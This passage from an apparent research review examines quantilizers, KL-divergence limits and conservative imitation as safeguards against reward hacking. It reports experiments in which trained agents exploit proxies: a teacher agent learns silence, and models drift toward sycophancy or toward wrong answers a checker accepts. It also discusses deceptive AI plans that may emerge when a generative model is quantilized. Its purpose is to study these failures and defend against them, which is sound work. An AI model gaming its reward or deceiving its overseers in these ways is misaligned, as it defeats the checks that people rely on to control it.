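Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the best policy raises the probability of only those actions that are optimal for the proxy. This holds even with a perfect imitator, because the limit allows a policy to move a little probability to actions that people never take.

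### What the silent teacher shows

The Mixtral experiment, in which an agent playing a teacher learned to say nothing, tests part of this argument. Its budgets of 10 and 20 nats correspond to quantilizing whole conversations at q of about one in 22,000 and one in 485 million, so the selection was very strong.

Much like the policy in the proof, the agent used most of its allowed KL divergence in the first few replies, to establish a pattern of silence. After several empty replies, the imitator itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing. This switch added divergence only once, and it fit more turns, and so more rewards, into the 256-token conversation.

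Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total budget the same, which halved the budget per token. Silence stayed about as common with a total budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. It should have become rarer if the budget per token determined how unusual the behavior was.

These results show that a learned policy can steer a real imitator into a simple, high-scoring pattern while diverging little from it. They don't test whether near-optimal behavior is generally simple, since silence would be simple whether or not it scored well. Mixtral also isn't an explicitly Bayesian imitator. The researchers discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others, so the results describe what happens when optimization succeeds.

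### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

An ordinary Bayesian imitator rules out an action only if it is certain that the demonstrator would never take it. Cohen and colleagues propose instead excluding an action whenever there is reasonable doubt about whether the demonstrator would take it. They summarize this as "don't do anything I mightn't do".

Their imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, and α is 0.1. The imitator keeps the model with weight 0.3, because 0.3 is more than a tenth of 0.9, but drops the one with weight 0.06, because 0.06 is less than a tenth of 0.96. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. If the two remaining models give an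 action probabilities of 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities now add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

This is the kind of lower bound on h(a) that makes a quantilizer's guarantee hold relative to people. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true model of the human demonstrator, then with probability at least 1 − δ that model is never dropped from the set. In that case, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does, and any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the human. Programs that switch to maximizing after July snow can't undermine this, because adding a model to the set can lower the minimum but never raise it.

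The system asks for help less and less over time. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, so the probability can exceed 10% only a finite number of times, though that number could be enormous. If the true model of a person takes a million bits to describe, α has to be below 2^−1,000,000, and the imitator must keep considering very implausible models until the evidence against them is overwhelming.

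Nobody knows how to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible models. They also acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit how far a system can surpass people.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter's main objection was that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what the demonstrator couldn't. Another replied that if designers can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. A third disagreed, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have taken the steps toward it. Difficulty surpassing the demonstrator is a real drawback of excluding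 doubtful actions, but it doesn't make the ordinary KL limit any safer.

Another participant compared the silent teacher to an adversarial example, such as an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. They suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens, because a summary of a silent lesson would look odd even when each token looks normal. But the divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between the full texts, so a penalty on summaries adds protection only if it has its own, tighter limit or uses a more accurate imitator.

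The paper's account of industry practice is also out of date. Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a predictive model, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work, including reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, sometimes omits the penalty. Omitting it removes a weak limit without adding a stronger one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers a substitute, which is to train the reward model to give deliberately low scores where it might be wrong. It finds that policies can then do well without a KL penalty, even far from the base model. If the reward model never overrates an action, the imitator's errors matter much less, because large-scale harm requires both an error by the imitator and an overrated action. But guaranteeing that the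 reward model never overrates an action is as difficult as guaranteeing a lower bound on h(a).

### The bound relative to the imitator

Taylor's bound still holds relative to the imitator, so even a quantilizer that selects for the imitator's errors differs from a maximizer. Suppose the imitator takes a catastrophic action once in a billion decisions. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes such an action at most once in ten million decisions, while a maximizer that ranks it first would take it every time.

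The reply depends on how safe the imitator is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. If they are right, a mild quantilizer inherits some of that safety. But for the quantilizer to be safe, the imitator's risk must be much smaller than q, and even smaller if there are many decisions. In the example, the risk over a million decisions could reach about 10%.

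No worst-case guarantee holds relative to the human demonstrators. Carey restates a theorem by Taylor that if a strategy ever takes an action no demonstrator takes, some cost function consistent with the demonstrations makes the strategy arbitrarily bad. Even 1% contamination is enough. A commenter on a forum post about quantilizing generative models, discussed at the end of this section, says the guarantee relative to the imitator also disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. Strictly, the inequality still holds, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. An error with a probability of one in a billion and a cost of a trillion adds 1,000 to the imitator's expected cost, and nobody would discover this by watching the imitator behave well for a year.

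### Sampling to find the failures

A quantilizer's errors already exist in the imitator's output, so developers can look for them by drawing samples. A maximizer's plan, by contrast, may not appear until the system carries it out. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error with probability p at least once, developers need about 3/p samples. That is 600 samples for an error with a probability of 0.5%, and three billion for an error with a probability of one in a billion.

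Sampling from the quantilizer leaves much less to review. An error that has a probability of one in 100,000 and ranks at the top makes up 1% of the choices at q = 0.1%. Reviewers then need to read about 300 selected outputs instead of 300,000 raw ones, although the computer still has to generate all 300,000.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this difference in a simple model. The base model nearly always produces a good output, but K different bad outputs have a combined probability of ε, and an automated judge overrates all of them. Experts label some outputs, and each label corrects the judge on that output alone. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1%, even 1.9 million labels on the base model's samples would probably leave about a dozen bad outputs uncorrected, and strong enough optimization would concentrate on those. About 20,000 labels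 are enough if the samples come from what the researchers call the envelope, which they obtain by optimizing the model against the flawed judge and then giving extra weight to that model's rarer outputs.

In experiments on clinical note writing and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with base-model samples left the reward hacking in place, while correcting it with envelope samples reduced it. Designers of a quantilizer could do something similar by sampling at a smaller q than they plan to use and asking reviewers whether a person would take each action. The experiments corrected a judge, not an imitator, so nobody has shown how well this would work.

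In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) search for failures more directly. They train a model to propose outputs that score badly, then lower the probability of those outputs. This helps with failures that the reward function scores badly, but it would miss forged invoices because the proxy overrates them.

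No amount of sampling covers situations that the tests leave out, and Cohen and colleagues expect problems in those situations. For example, a program that behaves normally until it snows in July will look normal in every test without July snow.

### Errors that do no harm

Many of an imitator's errors are nonsense, and acting on them may achieve nothing even when they score well. A quantilizer that mostly picks harmless gibberish has become a quantilizer over the imitator's errors, but it mainly loses usefulness.

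A better proxy can weaken this reassurance. One that penalizes gibberish removes the harmless errors from the top set and leaves those that look sensible. A commenter on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* similarly suggests that KL penalties mostly keep a model's sentences natural, and that a model can still write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead to flagrant reward hacking.

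The post itself gives a more hopeful view, noting that extreme, unexpected solutions were common in game-playing systems of the 2010s and seem rarer in language models. This may be because modern training limits how much each update changes the policy, which would make a system unlikely to adopt an extreme strategy unless similar ones had already worked for it. The observation is informal and doesn't isolate the cause, since language models also differ from the earlier systems in scale and in having learned from human text.

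### Drawing an error and steering toward it

Best-of-n and quantilizers sample from a fixed base distribution. Training changes the model being sampled, so an error that was rare at the start can become common. This is a strong reason to distinguish quantilizers from ordinary optimization, though recent experiments both support and complicate the argument.

In theory, a KL-regularized policy only filters the base model's answers. At the exact optimum, two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the base model, as do two actions in a quantilizer's top set. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether real training behaves like this. They taught a tiny network 64 single-digit multiplication problems and rewarded it with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one specific wrong answer to each problem. Before this training, 12.8% of the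 accepted answers were wrong, and a pure filter would have left that figure unchanged.

When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced the share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share ended at 16.0% on average, although the runs varied widely and half finished below 12.8%. With a larger learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. Because all the problems share the network's weights, a wrong answer becomes more likely on every problem when the checker accepts it on one, and less likely when the checker rejects it. In a control policy with separate parameters for each problem, the number of problems on which the checker accepted the answer made almost no difference. Training can therefore remove an isolated error that a quantilizer would keep, and strengthen one that the proxy rewards in many situations.

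Training can still strengthen an error only after the model has sampled it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. After the key fails twice, the better choice is to try another tool, such as a hammer, but the models rarely did so before reinforcement learning. The training compared groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and the models could learn to switch tools from a group only if at least one attempt in it switched and won.

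The expected number of such groups predicted which runs would learn. A run had a 10% chance of learning when about 10 were expected, a 50% chance at 35, and a 90% chance at 80. With 102,400 attempts in small groups, a 50% chance requires roughly one winning attempt in 2,900. Below the threshold, training made the rare action even rarer. When the switch appeared in one in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original data, no runs learned it with the standard amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much.

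After enough successes in a run, the model usually learned to switch tools for all nine types of obstacle. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points for an obstacle on which the model had never tried the alternative during training. A quantilizer can't do this, since success with one action doesn't change its probabilities for others. Switching tools was a good action, but the algorithm doesn't depend on that. If a proxy rewarded one kind of fraud often enough, training might similarly generalize to kinds the model had never tried.

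*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found signs of steering in larger models that work with images and text. In some settings, outputs whose proxy reward had risen during training were more likely than average to be rejected by a more reliable judge. When the reward for questions about charts depended only on the format of the answer, the reward rose 4.7-fold but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Selecting among fixed samples could also make such outputs more common, so these results show that optimization favored errors but not how much steering contributed.

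### Quantilizing a language model

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers the most practical version of the idea, which is to prompt a language model to write as a good person attempting a task, draw many samples and keep one of the best. As q falls, the samples may come from people more capable than any alive, from an ordinary expert on an exceptionally good day, or from something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

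An imitator's error would be much more dangerous if it produced a deceptive AI's plan than if it were random. Such a plan might score well because a capable optimizer devised it, so a quantilizer selecting among the imitator's errors could carry out a maximizer's plans without being a maximizer itself.

Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. It also takes a lot of compute, since selecting the best of 1,024 samples provides only 10 bits of optimization and each further bit doubles the number of samples. One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. They considered an unsafe training distribution a bigger problem than the statistical tradeoff. That fits the mixture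 model, in which mild selection is safe when ε is small and no value of q is safe when ε is large.

The prompt is also a form of selection. In a forum note, Carey describes a language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write the prompt, which makes any guarantee very weak. If a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, the model's continuations can be up to a billion times as common as they are in human text. Choosing the best of 100 continuations raises that limit to 100 billion. A designer who counts only the 100 samples would greatly underestimate the selection strength.

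To avoid some of the computation that sampling requires, commenters on Jermyn's post also suggested training a student model on the selected outputs, or repeatedly training a model on its own outputs so that its standard of good work gradually improves. Jermyn thought it plausible that such a path could lead continuously from an average human to a very dangerous model.

The mathematics of the top set supports that worry. If a student copies a quantilizer's output perfectly, quantilizing the student at q with the same proxy is the same as quantilizing the original imitator at q². Six rounds at q = 0.1 are then equivalent to one round at q = one in a million. In the example with a thousand equally likely frauds, that is below the one in 200,000 at which the system fully maximizes the proxy, so the final system would commit the highest-scoring fraud every time, even though no round used more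 than about ten samples per decision.
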